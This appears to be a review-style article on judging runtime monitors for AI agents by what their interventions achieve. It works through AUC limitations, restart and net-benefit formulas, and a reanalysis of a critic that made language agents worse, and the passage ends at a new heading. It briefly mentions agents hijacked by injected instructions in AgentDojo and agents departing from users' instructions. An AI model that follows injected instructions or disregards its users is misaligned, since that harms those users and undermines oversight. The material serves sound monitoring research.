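# Judging runtime monitors by what their interventions achieve

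## How an alarm becomes an outcome

A runtime monitor is a program, model or rule that scores a system's behaviour while the system runs and can raise an alarm. The system may be a chatbot, a robot or an AI agent, meaning a language model that works through a task in many steps by running commands, clicking through web pages or calling other programs. Hospitals monitor patients in a similar way, using software that reads incoming laboratory results and vital signs and alerts a doctor when they look dangerous. Developers add monitors to AI systems because tests before release cannot cover every situation that arises in use, and because an agent can take actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a payment or deleting a file.

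An alarm does good or harm only through the intervention, which is whatever happens once the alarm fires. But researchers usually compare monitors by how well their scores separate runs that go wrong from runs that go well, where a run is one attempt at a task from start to finish. They make this comparison before anyone has acted on an alarm. Working out whether it predicts the results of acting takes some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

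### Monitors and their responses

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) describe about the simplest design possible in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. A second model reads the output as it appears and estimates at each step the probability that the output is still correct or harmless. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a single fixed threshold. Schirmer and colleagues used a model that grades individual reasoning steps for solutions to mathematics problems, and Llama Guard, a classifier of harmful text, for conversations. They leave open whether the alarm halts the output, calls in a stronger checker or brings in a human reviewer.

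Responses to an alarm fall into four broad kinds. Blocking, the bluntest, stops an action before it runs, such as a command that would delete a folder of family photographs from a laptop the agent is tidying. Restarting discards the attempt and begins again. For example, when a coding agent has rewritten the same line for an hour, a supervising program gives a fresh agent the original files. Resampling is a small-scale restart in which the model draws another answer from the same point. Steering keeps the run going but tries to change its course, as when a travel assistant comparing flights for the wrong month receives a message to check the dates. Escalating hands the decision to a person or a stronger model, as when a manager must review an unusually large refund that a customer-service agent has proposed.

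The right response to an alarm depends partly on what is at risk. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* ties the need for monitoring to an action's stakes and how easily it can be reversed, so a financial transfer calls for tighter control than an edit in a test environment. It also warns that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm the people who handle the alarms.

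All four responses need a yes-or-no trigger, but most monitors produce a number, so the developer chooses a threshold to convert the number into a trigger. Two rates then describe the monitor at that threshold. The detection rate is the share of bad runs, those that would go wrong without intervention, on which the alarm fires. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs that would have gone well on which the alarm fires. A threshold together with its two rates is called an operating point. The base rate is the share of all runs that would go wrong without intervention. It depends on the system and its tasks, so changing the threshold doesn't affect it.

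The same monitor can be useful at more than one threshold. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that fires when an agent cycles too often through the same few states. At a strict threshold, it caught 11.3% of failures with no false alarms, which suits an automatic reset. At a looser threshold, it caught 85.2% of failures, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. The paper recommends the looser threshold for alerting a human operator, who can easily ignore a false alarm.

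### What the AUC measures

Sweeping the threshold from its strictest setting to its loosest, and plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at each setting, traces out the ROC curve (for receiver operating characteristic). The AUC is the area under this curve; many papers write AUROC. It also has a more intuitive reading, which *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives as a formula. Draw one bad run and one good run at random. Then

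AUC = P(the bad run scores higher) + ½ × P(the two scores are equal).

A monitor that guesses gets 0.5 and one that separates the runs perfectly gets 1.

The AUC averages over every pair of one bad run and one good run, so it doesn't show where on the curve a monitor is strong. With 10 bad runs and 100 good ones, there are 1,000 pairs. Monitor A scores eight of the bad runs above all the good ones and the other two above 50 good runs each, so it orders 8 × 100 + 2 × 50 = 900 pairs correctly. Monitor B scores all ten bad runs just below its ten highest-scoring good runs. Each bad run therefore scores above 90 good ones, and B also orders 900 pairs correctly. Both monitors have an AUC of 0.90, but which one catches more bad runs depends on whether an operator sets the threshold so that the alarm fires on one good run in the hundred or on ten.

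| | AUC | Bad runs caught at a 1% false-alarm rate | Bad runs caught at a 10% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 0.90 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Monitor B | 0.90 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

An operator who must keep false alarms rare needs monitor A, and one who can live with a 10% rate should prefer monitor B.

Real monitors come close to this artificial example. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors that read a language model's internal activity while it worked as an agent in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which instructions hidden in the agent's incoming data try to hijack it. One monitor had an AUC of 0.92, but at the threshold Gao had set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's instruction. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases beforehand, so the zero is a rough estimate. Gao also reports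 that a change to the monitor lowered its AUC but made it more useful at the 10% false-alarm setting.

Timing produces a similar gap. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. On finished runs, the monitor had an AUC of 0.828. Since failing runs tend to be long, a plain count of the tokens (small chunks of text) the agent had produced scored 0.802, and the difference was not statistically significant. But intervening during a run requires an alarm before it ends. With a 20% limit on false alarms, the monitor detected 56% of failures while the runs were still in progress, compared with 38% for the token count.

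False alarms also accumulate over a long run, because the monitor can be wrong at every step. If each step of a good run has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, over ten steps and 64% over twenty. A developer who measures false alarms only per step will therefore badly underestimate how many good runs they affect. Setting a strict threshold also takes a lot of data. Gao calculates that certifying a 5% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent good runs, and meeting that minimum does not guarantee that the threshold will catch many failures. In one of Gao's test settings, only 23 good runs were available, so the procedure set no threshold.

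### The case for detection scores

Researchers who report the AUC generally know that it leaves out the operating point, but they have good reasons to report it. The first is that the AUC is easy to compute. Anyone with a store of finished runs labelled as successes or failures can score a new monitor on all of them in an afternoon, without interrupting a live system. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) describe the same advantage in medicine in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*. Given blood markers and biopsy results for a group of men, a statistician can immediately compute an AUC, while an analyst who wants to know whether the test is worth using must first collect data on the harms of biopsy and of missed cancers. Vickers and colleagues regard accuracy measures as key in the earlier stages of developing a test, when its makers need to find out what to improve.

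The AUC can also be calculated without choosing an alarm threshold. The developer of a monitor often does not know how many false alarms a future operator will tolerate, and *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a tutorial, argues that a threshold-free summary is often more informative until the threshold is set. The AUC also does not depend on the base rate. In the tutorial's example, one classifier has an AUC of 0.934 both in a group where half the cases are positive and in a group where 5% are. This is useful in safety work, where real failures may be rare and researchers add extra ones to their test sets. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that detect unfamiliar situations, uses the AUC as its main threshold-free measure partly for this reason, and reports false alarms and delays separately.

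Finally, the same monitor can be used to trigger different responses. Kumar and colleagues present their alarm as suitable for stopping a run, declining the task or escalating it. When they used it to hand doubtful runs to a stronger model, the number of fully solved tasks rose from 290 to 305 out of 361. A developer who scored the monitor only by the result of that handover would have to evaluate it again after switching to restarts. All of these uses also require some ability to detect failure, because an alarm that fires equally often on good and bad runs is no better than choosing which runs to interrupt at random.

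This is a strong case for measuring detection, but a weaker one for measuring only detection. Detection and false-alarm rates don't depend on how often runs go wrong, but the share of alarms that are correct does. Suppose a monitor has a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. If half of all runs go wrong, nine in ten alarms are correct. If 5% go wrong, fewer than one in three are correct, even with the same monitor and threshold. An operator who acts on those alarms will mostly interrupt healthy runs, so the effect of interruption on healthy runs becomes what matters.

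### From alarms to successes and failures

The simplest intervention to analyse is a restart. Suppose that the system abandons its attempt after every alarm and starts a new one, which succeeds with probability R. Runs without an alarm end as they would have without the monitor, so only runs with an alarm can change the success rate.

Some of the alarmed runs would have failed. They make up (base rate × detection rate) of all runs, and a fraction R of them now succeed. These are recoveries. Other alarmed runs would have succeeded. They make up ((1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate) of all runs, and a fraction 1 − R of them now fail, which makes them disruptions. Subtracting the disruptions from the recoveries gives

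gain in success = (base rate × detection rate × R) − ((1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate × (1 − R)).

Jain and Vedam (2026) derive this identity in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* and illustrate it with a fixed monitor. The base rate of failure is 50%, the detection rate 90% and the false-alarm rate 10%, so the monitor classifies 90% of runs correctly whatever happens after an alarm. With these inputs, the formula simplifies to 0.5R − 0.05. In 1,000 runs, the alarm fires on 450 of the 500 that would fail and 50 of the 500 that would succeed.

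| Chance R that the fresh attempt succeeds | Failures recovered | Successes lost | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | −5 points |
| 0.1 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 225 | 25 | +20 points |
| 0.8 | 360 | 10 | +35 points |

The monitor's AUC, accuracy and operating point are the same in every row. Jain and Vedam make clear that the inputs are hypothetical, but the spread is plausible. In their experiments, a restart rule tuned on one coding model sharply lowered the success rate of another.

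Rearranging the formula shows that a restart helps on average when R, the fresh attempt's success rate, is greater than the share of alarms that are false. With a base rate of 50%, that share is 10%, which is why the table crosses zero at R = 0.1. With the same detection and false-alarm rates but a base rate of 10%, half of all alarms are false, so the fresh attempt must succeed more than half the time. At a base rate of 5%, it must succeed more than about 68% of the time. A monitor that improves a weak agent's results can therefore worsen a strong agent's, unless the strong agent's fresh attempts succeed often enough to make up for the higher share of false alarms.

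If a restart were an independent new run with all the original time and budget, it would succeed as often as the average run, and R would equal 1 − base rate. The formula would then give a gain of base rate × (1 − base rate) × (detection rate − false-alarm rate). This is positive for any monitor that does better than chance, and it grows with the gap between the two rates, so the advocates of detection scores are right in this case that better detection means better outcomes. In practice, the agent has already spent part of its budget when the alarm fires, so the fresh attempt has less to work with and R falls below 1 − base rate by an amount that detection scores don't measure.

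At R = 0.8 in the example, the monitor raises success by 35 points, only five more than an operator could gain without a monitor by restarting every run, which would raise success from 50% to 80%. A perfect alarm, which fired on every bad run and no good one, would gain 40 points. Under these assumptions, the most any alarm can gain is base rate × R. When R is zero, even a perfect alarm rescues no runs, although stopping a run that is going to fail may still save money.

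The formula assumes that the restart returns the task to its original state, that the monitor uses none of the budget, and that the fresh attempt's result is independent of both the alarm and the original run's outcome. Jain and Vedam impose the last condition for one fixed task at a time, and it can easily fail across a mixture of tasks. Suppose that the bad runs come from hard tasks, where a fresh attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and the good runs come from easy tasks, where it succeeds 90% of the time. The average R is 0.5, so the formula predicts a gain of 20 points. The true gain is 0.45 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 0.1, or 4 points. R must be measured on the runs where the alarm fires, because hard tasks stay hard on the second attempt.

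Other interventions need a looser version of the formula, because their rescue and disruption rates need not sum to 1, as R and 1 − R do for a restart. A warning message, for example, might rescue 10% of the failing runs that receive it and derail 30% of the healthy ones. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) base their analysis of language agents on this balance of recoveries and disruptions. Blocking a harmful action improves safety almost by definition, while blocking a harmless one reduces usefulness, so somebody has to decide how much usefulness to give up for a given gain in safety. In every case, the quantity to measure is the intervention effect, which is the outcome with the intervention minus the outcome without it, starting from the same state.

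### When the riskiest runs are the right ones to interrupt

Setting a threshold on a risk score means intervening in the runs most likely to fail, but an operator would rather intervene in the runs where it would help most. The two policies agree when the effect of intervening never falls as risk increases.

The effect of restarting a run is R, the chance that the restart succeeds, minus the run's chance of success if left alone. If R is the same for every run, the effect rises point for point with the risk of failure, so ranking runs by risk also ranks them by benefit. The two rankings still match if R falls as risk rises, provided it falls more slowly than the run's own chance of success. If R falls faster than that, the rankings no longer match. For example, one run might have a 60% risk of failure and a 70% chance of success if restarted, while another has a 95% risk of failure and a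 10% chance of success if restarted. A restart adds 30 percentage points to the first run's chance of success and 5 to the second's, but any threshold between the two risks interrupts only the second.

*Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) also defines an intervention's advantage as the difference in expected value between intervening and continuing. It finds that high risk alone is not enough to determine what to do with a language agent. Among moments with a failure score above 0.7, intervening was the best action in 46% and quitting the task was best in 48%, and the two kinds of moments were mixed together across the range of scores.

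Evidence from outside AI on whether benefit usually rises with risk is mixed and noisy. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) reanalysed five randomised trials: capital grants to very poor families in India, a job-training programme, a licorice solution against sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and small school classes. For each trial, they predicted how people would fare without treatment and then estimated how the benefit varied with that prediction. People at higher risk seemed to benefit more in most of the trials, but the relationship was flat in the job-training programme, and the estimates were all so uncertain that little of the trend was statistically significant. Choosing people by risk tended to do better than choosing them at random, but the data could not establish the difference.

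Predicting an intervention's benefit directly can lead to worse decisions than predicting the outcome. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, point out that a decision requires only choosing the right action, which a crude score may do even when its numbers are wrong. Effects are typically small and hard to estimate, while outcomes are easier to predict, so when the two are correlated, predicting outcomes may lead to better choices. They tested this on almost 14 million users in a randomised advertising experiment. One model estimated how much an advertisement changed each person's chance of buying. Another, trained only on people who had not seen the advertisement, predicted who would buy without seeing it. At every level of spending, the second model chose whom to target at least as well as the first.

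So a risk score can be a reasonable stand-in for a benefit score. Fernández-Loría and Provost propose judging either score by its regret, the average gap between the best available outcome and the one the decision rule obtains. An error then adds almost nothing to regret if both actions lead to much the same result, but a great deal if it throws away a nearly finished success. But regret, like the condition about rising benefit, depends on what happens under each action, so it can't be measured from unassisted runs alone.

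### Net benefit

Medical statisticians faced a version of this problem two decades ago. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, wanted to judge a diagnostic model by its consequences without running a full study of costs and harms, and proposed a measure called net benefit. It begins with the threshold probability p, the lowest risk of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. A man who would accept a biopsy at a 10% risk of aggressive prostate cancer, but not at 9%, in effect regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, since a risk of 10% means odds of one to nine. Net benefit uses those odds to charge for false alarms:

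net benefit = (base rate × detection rate) − ((1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate × p/(1 − p)).

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use the example of a test that detects 40% of aggressive cancers with a 10% false-alarm rate, among men of whom 10% have such a cancer. At a threshold of p = 10%, the net benefit is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. The test is worth as much as one that found three cancers per hundred men and caused no unnecessary biopsies. A biopsy for everyone has a net benefit of zero at the same threshold, so the test is better, which its AUC could not have shown. They also show how a model with a good AUC can do harm. If all its predicted risks were divided by ten, the ranking of patients would not change, but a man whose risk is 40% would be told it is 4% and would not get a biopsy.

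The formula accounts for the treatment's effect only through the threshold p. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg illustrate this with a preventive heart drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, and the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, treatment is worthwhile for patients whose risk is at least 10%. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold drops to 5%. Net benefit therefore assumes that whoever picks the threshold already has a fair idea of how well the treatment works, and it counts the same gain for every correctly identified patient.

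The restart formula is net benefit with that assumption written out. Setting p to 1 − R and multiplying the net benefit by R makes the two expressions identical. But for a monitored agent, R, the success rate of a fresh attempt, may be unknown. An operator who considers a missed failure nine times as bad as a needless restart would choose p = 10%, which gives the monitor in Jain and Vedam's example a high net benefit of 0.44. By choosing that p, the operator has implicitly assumed that fresh attempts succeed 90% of the time. If they actually succeed 5% of the time, acting on the alarms lowers the success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

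## An accurate critic that made language agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues at the AI company Writer took a monitor with an AUC of 0.94 and counted the recoveries and disruptions caused by acting on its alarms. With these interventions, one agent's success rate on a question-answering benchmark fell from 64% to about 38%.

Vasudev and colleagues' monitor is a critic, a small language model (0.6 billion parameters) that reads what an agent has done so far and estimates the probability that the run will fail. They trained it on 7,636 steps from agents' runs, labelling each step with the final result of its run, and tested it on 1,372 steps from tasks outside the training set. The AUC was 0.98 for an agent built on the language model Qwen-3-8B, 0.97 for GLM-4.7 and 0.90 for MiniMax-M2.1.

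When the estimate rose above 0.6, one of two interventions followed. Rollback undid the agent's last action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. Append let the action stand but added a message that the critic predicted failure and the agent should reconsider. The agent could take at most 15 actions per task, and the critic could intervene at most three times. Vasudev and colleagues tried both interventions with the critic's raw probabilities and with calibrated ones, which are less extreme. Calibration doesn't change the critic's ranking of an agent's steps or the AUC for that agent, but it cut interventions on GLM-4.7 from 2.5 to 0.7 per task.

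The agents worked on three benchmarks: 100 HotPotQA questions that require combining facts from several documents, 30 GAIA assistant tasks that involve web browsing and other tools, and 202 ALFWorld household chores in a text simulation.

### Recoveries and disruptions

Vasudev and colleagues ran each task with the agent alone and again with the critic on, then sorted the pairs of results into four cells.

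| | Fails with the critic | Succeeds with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fails alone | A: still fails | C: recovery |
| Succeeds alone | B: disruption | D: still succeeds |

Three rates summarise the table. The base rate of failure, p, is (A + C) divided by the number of tasks. The recovery rate, r, is C/(A + C), the share of failing tasks that the intervention turns into successes. The disruption rate, d, is B/(B + D), the share of successful tasks that it turns into failures. Then

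change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d,

which is positive only if p is greater than d/(r + d). For example, an intervention that rescues 20% of failing tasks and derails 30% of successful ones helps only an agent that fails more than 60% of the time.

In the restart formula, R was the success rate of a fresh attempt after an alarm. The recovery rate r instead covers all failing tasks, including those on which the critic never fires, so it depends on the critic's detection rate. Likewise, d depends on the false-alarm rate. Vasudev and colleagues argue that r and d mostly reflect how the agent reacts to being interrupted, and that the critic's accuracy is therefore secondary. But a critic with fewer false alarms would lower d even if the agent reacted to each alarm as before.

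### Results on the three benchmarks

The table gives the success rate of each agent alone and the range across the four variants (rollback or append, raw or calibrated).

| Benchmark | Agent | Alone | With the critic, worst to best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
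| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

No variant beat the agent alone on HotPotQA or GAIA. MiniMax-M2.1's losses are far too large to be due to chance, since its three HotPotQA runs without the critic scored between 61% and 69%. The other losses are less certain, especially on GAIA, where Vasudev and colleagues calculate that 30 tasks with three runs each can reliably detect only changes of about 12 points or more.

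On ALFWorld, where agents usually fail, the best result was a gain of 2.8 points for Qwen-3-8B with uncalibrated append. The reported one-sided p-value is 0.014. If that figure has not already been corrected for the four variants tried, the correction described in the paper would raise it to about 0.056. The paper treats the gain as indicating the direction of the effect, not its precise size. The text also reports a 4.7-point gain for rollback in the full ALFWorld evaluation, but the tables show at most 2.1 points (from 5.8% to 7.9%), and the 4.7 comes from a smaller pilot. The critic had no ALFWorld runs in its training data, and its AUC of 0.94 comes from the other two benchmarks. The critic therefore made agents worse on the kinds of task where it had proved accurate, and helped slightly on a kind where its accuracy was unknown.

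### The ALFWorld pilot

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks with and without the critic, estimating p, r and d, and deploying the critic only if p exceeds the threshold by a safe margin. They tried this with Qwen-3-8B on 50 ALFWorld tasks. The agent alone failed about 89% of the time, r was about 12% and d was about 56%. The threshold was therefore 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or about 82%. Since 89% is higher, the rule predicted a gain.

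These percentages fit 150 pairs of runs, three per task, in which the agent alone succeeded 16 times. The intervention would then have disrupted 9 of the 16 successes and recovered 16 of the 134 failures, for a net gain of 7 successes, or 4.7 percentage points. This is weak evidence, because the disruption rate is based on only 16 runs and the net gain could be due to chance. If each of the 25 changed results had been equally likely to be a recovery or a disruption, there would have been 16 or more recoveries about 11% of the time.

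The rule always gets the direction right on the runs that supplied its inputs, because p exceeds d/(r + d) exactly when recoveries outnumber disruptions, so it has to be tested on other runs. In the full ALFWorld evaluation, the agent alone succeeded only 5.8% of the time. With that rate and the pilot's r and d, the formula correctly predicts that rollback would help, but it predicts a gain of about 8 points, far more than the actual gains of 1.1 points with calibration and 2.1 without.

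### Was it the critic or the intervention?

A badly chosen threshold does not seem to explain why the critic hurt performance. Vasudev and colleagues tried six thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 for calibrated rollback with Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA. Success ranged from 43% to 54%, always below the 57% of the agent alone. Differences between neighbouring thresholds mean little, because success at 0.6 was 51% in this test but 54.7% in the main results for the same setting.

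Vasudev and colleagues also replaced the critic with random interventions at the same rate. The success rate was 49%, close to the critic's 51% in the same test. Intervening randomly on half of all steps lowered it to 41.7%. They conclude that most of the harm came from interrupting the agent, whatever triggered the interruption. But the result could also mean that the critic was hardly selective in live use, despite its AUC.

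Some evidence supports this second reading. In one set of runs with Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, the agent alone solved 58 of 100 tasks. When the critic was switched on, it intervened three times, the maximum allowed, on 78 tasks. At least 36 tasks must belong to both groups, so the critic reached its limit on at least 62% of the tasks that the agent could solve alone. Part of the explanation may be that the AUC compares individual steps. A long failing run contributes many steps to the test set and a quick correct answer only one or two, so a high AUC is weak evidence of how often the critic leaves a successful run alone.

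A larger critic did not detect failures better. A critic with 14 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.905 with the same training settings, and the best of four configurations reached 0.927. The training data, drawn from only two benchmarks, were probably the limiting factor. Vasudev and colleagues ran all their intervention experiments with the small critic, so they did not test how a much more accurate one would affect an agent's results.

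The paper estimates the most that perfect prediction could gain by allowing calibrated rollback only on tasks that the agent had failed alone. On HotPotQA, this ceiling would raise success by 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. The gap between each ceiling and the actual result is the share of tasks lost to disruption, so r and d can be worked out.

| Agent | Fails alone (p) | Recoveries per 100 tasks | Disruptions per 100 tasks | r | d | Threshold d/(r + d) |
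|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 43% | 7.7 | 10.0 | 18% | 18% | 49% |
| GLM-4.7 | 30% | 4.7 | 6.3 | 16% | 9% | 36% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 36% | 4.0 | 29.5 | 11% | 46% | 81% |

The ceilings are low, so even flawless detection could not make this kind of rollback very useful. But it would have spared MiniMax-M2.1 almost 30 disruptions per 100 tasks. Accuracy therefore looks secondary only for the possible gain, and matters a great deal for the possible harm. (The paper's appendix also pools HotPotQA and GAIA and counts 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions for MiniMax-M2.1. Those counts would leave its success rate almost unchanged, so the success rates are the better guide.)

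Where disruptions are common, Vasudev and colleagues suggest running the agent twice and keeping the better attempt. According to their tables, this could improve results on HotPotQA by at most 6.7 to 11 points, which is less than the 11 to 17 points given in their text but still more than rollback could achieve. Reaching that maximum would require a perfect judge of finished runs. When the critic chose between two attempts, results rose by 1.5 points for GLM-4.7 and fell by 2.6 for Qwen-3-8B, but the attempts differed on only 11 and 8 tasks, too few to draw firm conclusions.

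The timing of the interventions also explains some of the damage. In every disruption that Vasudev and colleagues analysed, the agent alone had solved the task within its first two steps. When asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, Qwen-3-8B had the right answer immediately. The critic intervened, the agent began searching, the search set off another alarm, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax-M2.1 gave no answer on 3.3% of HotPotQA tasks without the critic and on 46.1% with it. That increase alone could account for the model's collapse.

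All the disrupted successes were quick ones, but this is less striking if nearly all successes on HotPotQA were quick. Better evidence comes from a rule that allowed interventions only after step 5. It scored 53%, which was higher than random interventions at the critic's rate but lower than the agent alone. On ALFWorld, delaying interventions removed their benefit. Qwen-3-8B stayed at its original 5.8% with late append and fell to 4.3% with late rollback. Early interruptions seem to hurt an agent that usually starts well and help one that usually starts badly.

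### Two untouched runs also disagree

All these recoveries and disruptions come from comparing two separate runs of the same task. The review *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026) adopts p, r and d on the condition that both outcomes of a pair can be evaluated. A separate run doesn't quite meet this condition, because it shows how another attempt went rather than how the attempt with the alarm would have gone without it.

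Agents' results vary a good deal from one attempt to the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times each on 500 real software problems. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs, even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most likely next token. In one example, two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one agent wrote that it would search for a particular piece of code, the other wrote that it would check the source, and only the second solved the problem. One agent had mixed results on 37% of the problems over five attempts.

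Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, and a researcher runs it twice without a critic. On average, 25 tasks will fail the first time and succeed the second, and 25 will succeed the first time and fail the second. If the researcher labelled the second run "with intervention", the table would show 25 recoveries and 25 disruptions, with r and d both at 50%, even though no critic had intervened.

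The net change doesn't have this problem. If a task succeeds with probability s alone and t with the intervention, and the two runs are independent, the chance of a recovery is (1 − s) × t and the chance of a disruption is s × (1 − t). The difference is t − s, the true effect. For example, if an intervention lowers the chance of success on every task from 50% to 40%, the expected net change is −10 percentage points.

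| Second run | Expected recoveries | Expected disruptions | Apparent r | Apparent d | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| With the harmful intervention | 20 | 30 | 40% | 60% | −10 points |

The second row seems to describe an intervention that rescues many runs and ruins even more, but this one helps no task at all.

Rerun variation also distorts the threshold. When an intervention does nothing, the expected numbers of recoveries and disruptions are equal, and d/(r + d) equals p, the agent's own failure rate on those tasks. A useless intervention would therefore produce a threshold close to the failure rate. Qwen-3-8B's thresholds were 49% on HotPotQA, where it failed 43% of the time, and 82% in the ALFWorld pilot, where it failed 89% of the time. Much of the difference between the two thresholds may reflect task difficulty, so a threshold from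 one set of tasks is a poor guide to the threshold on another.

Running the baseline twice with the critic off would measure this variation directly. Vasudev and colleagues' ceiling for keeping the better of two attempts gives a rough estimate, assuming the critic intervened in neither. The ceiling counts an extra success whenever the first attempt fails and the second succeeds. For Qwen-3-8B, it implies that about 11 tasks in 100 switch from failure to success, and about as many from success to failure. In the one set of runs for which the paper lists individual changes, the rollback runs had 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions, no more than rerunning alone might produce. When the critic was tested as a judge, Qwen-3-8B's attempts differed on eight tasks, which suggests less variation but still enough to explain a good part of those 18 changes.

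Rerun variation makes the small effects in the paper hard to interpret, but not MiniMax-M2.1's loss of 25.5 points. Its ceiling also implies that reruns would produce about 11 switches each way, whereas with rollback there were 4 recoveries and 29.5 disruptions. Those 7 fewer recoveries and 18.5 more disruptions account for the whole loss.

Random variation between runs also limits what a 50-task pilot can show. If each task has an even chance of success, the difference between two 50-task runs without interventions has a standard deviation of 10 points, or about 6 points when averaged over three pairs of runs. The pilot would almost certainly reveal a loss like MiniMax-M2.1's, but it could easily miss a 3-point gain or show one that isn't there. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent on their 500 problems. In *Identical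 Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

Software runs can at least be repeated. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that a language model can answer the same question again with no memory of its first answer, whereas a doctor can't undo a treatment to see what would have happened. Wang finds that the variation between repeated answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging over repeated runs makes comparisons much more precise. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) already reports three runs of every unmodified agent and uses their spread to judge changes. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) instead starts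 both continuations from the same saved state, which removes the differences that arise before the intervention.

### What a warning can do

Rollback and append are deliberately simple. The append message tells the agent that something may be wrong but not what, and Vasudev and colleagues treat the resulting disruption as a baseline for better designs to improve on. When they removed the message, Qwen-3-8B's HotPotQA score rose from 49.7% to 52.0% and GLM-4.7's fell from 71.0% to 68.7%. An append without a message should leave the agent nothing to react to, yet Qwen-3-8B still scored 5 points lower than when it ran alone, so differences of this size may be noise. When they replaced the stock message with an explanation written by the agent's own model, Qwen-3-8B's score rose to 54.0% but MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

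A bare warning may make models abandon right answers because they defer too much to contradiction. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that language models give much more weight to advice against their answer than to advice in its favour. Append may also cause trouble because it leaves the bad action in the transcript. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that when a failed tool call and its error message were in the transcript, small models wrote exactly the same call again in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from the call itself, not the error message.

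More specific guidance has had better results. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that watches coding agents for loops, failed tool calls and departures from the user's instructions, then tells the agent what to do instead. After a single intervention, the misbehaviour stopped in 91% of cases, according to a language model acting as judge. That figure lacks a comparison group that received no guidance, and Nanda and colleagues note that some agents had already recovered by the time delayed guidance arrived. Two randomised comparisons found improvements much smaller than the 91% figure suggests. In one, the detector found misbehaviour in 18.6% of its checks when it only watched and in 15.1% when it also gave guidance. In the other, which lasted 15 days, engineers had to step in 4.2% less often per session. Neither result shows whether the finished code was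 any better.

The same caution applies to *DoVer* (Ma et al., 2026), whose targeted corrections turned 18% to 28% of failed runs into successes. *DoVer* intervened only on runs that had already failed, so it could not observe disruptions. Some of those runs might also have succeeded on a second attempt without any correction.

Repeated interventions can do harm even when each one is well chosen. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a controller that tells an agent whether to ask the user, look something up or act. The training data record what happens when the agent carries on alone after one intervention, so they don't cover the effects of repeated interventions. They compared five rules for limiting the controller and found that results depended closely on how often it overrode the agent. Only one rule kept a positive effect after they reweighted the results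 by type of task. Under that rule, the controller hands the rest of the run back to the agent once it has proposed the same kind of action three times in a row.

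## The same alarm followed by different restarts in coding agents

Vasudev and colleagues could not fully separate the quality of their critic from the effects of interrupting the agent. A cleaner test keeps the alarm fixed and changes only the response to it. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) did this with coding agents in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, comparing two ways of restarting the runs that one monitor had flagged. For an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B, restarting from scratch raised the success rate from 66.6% to 66.8%, while a restart that also offered the agent its earlier edits raised it to 71.8%.

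### The monitor and its false-alarm budget

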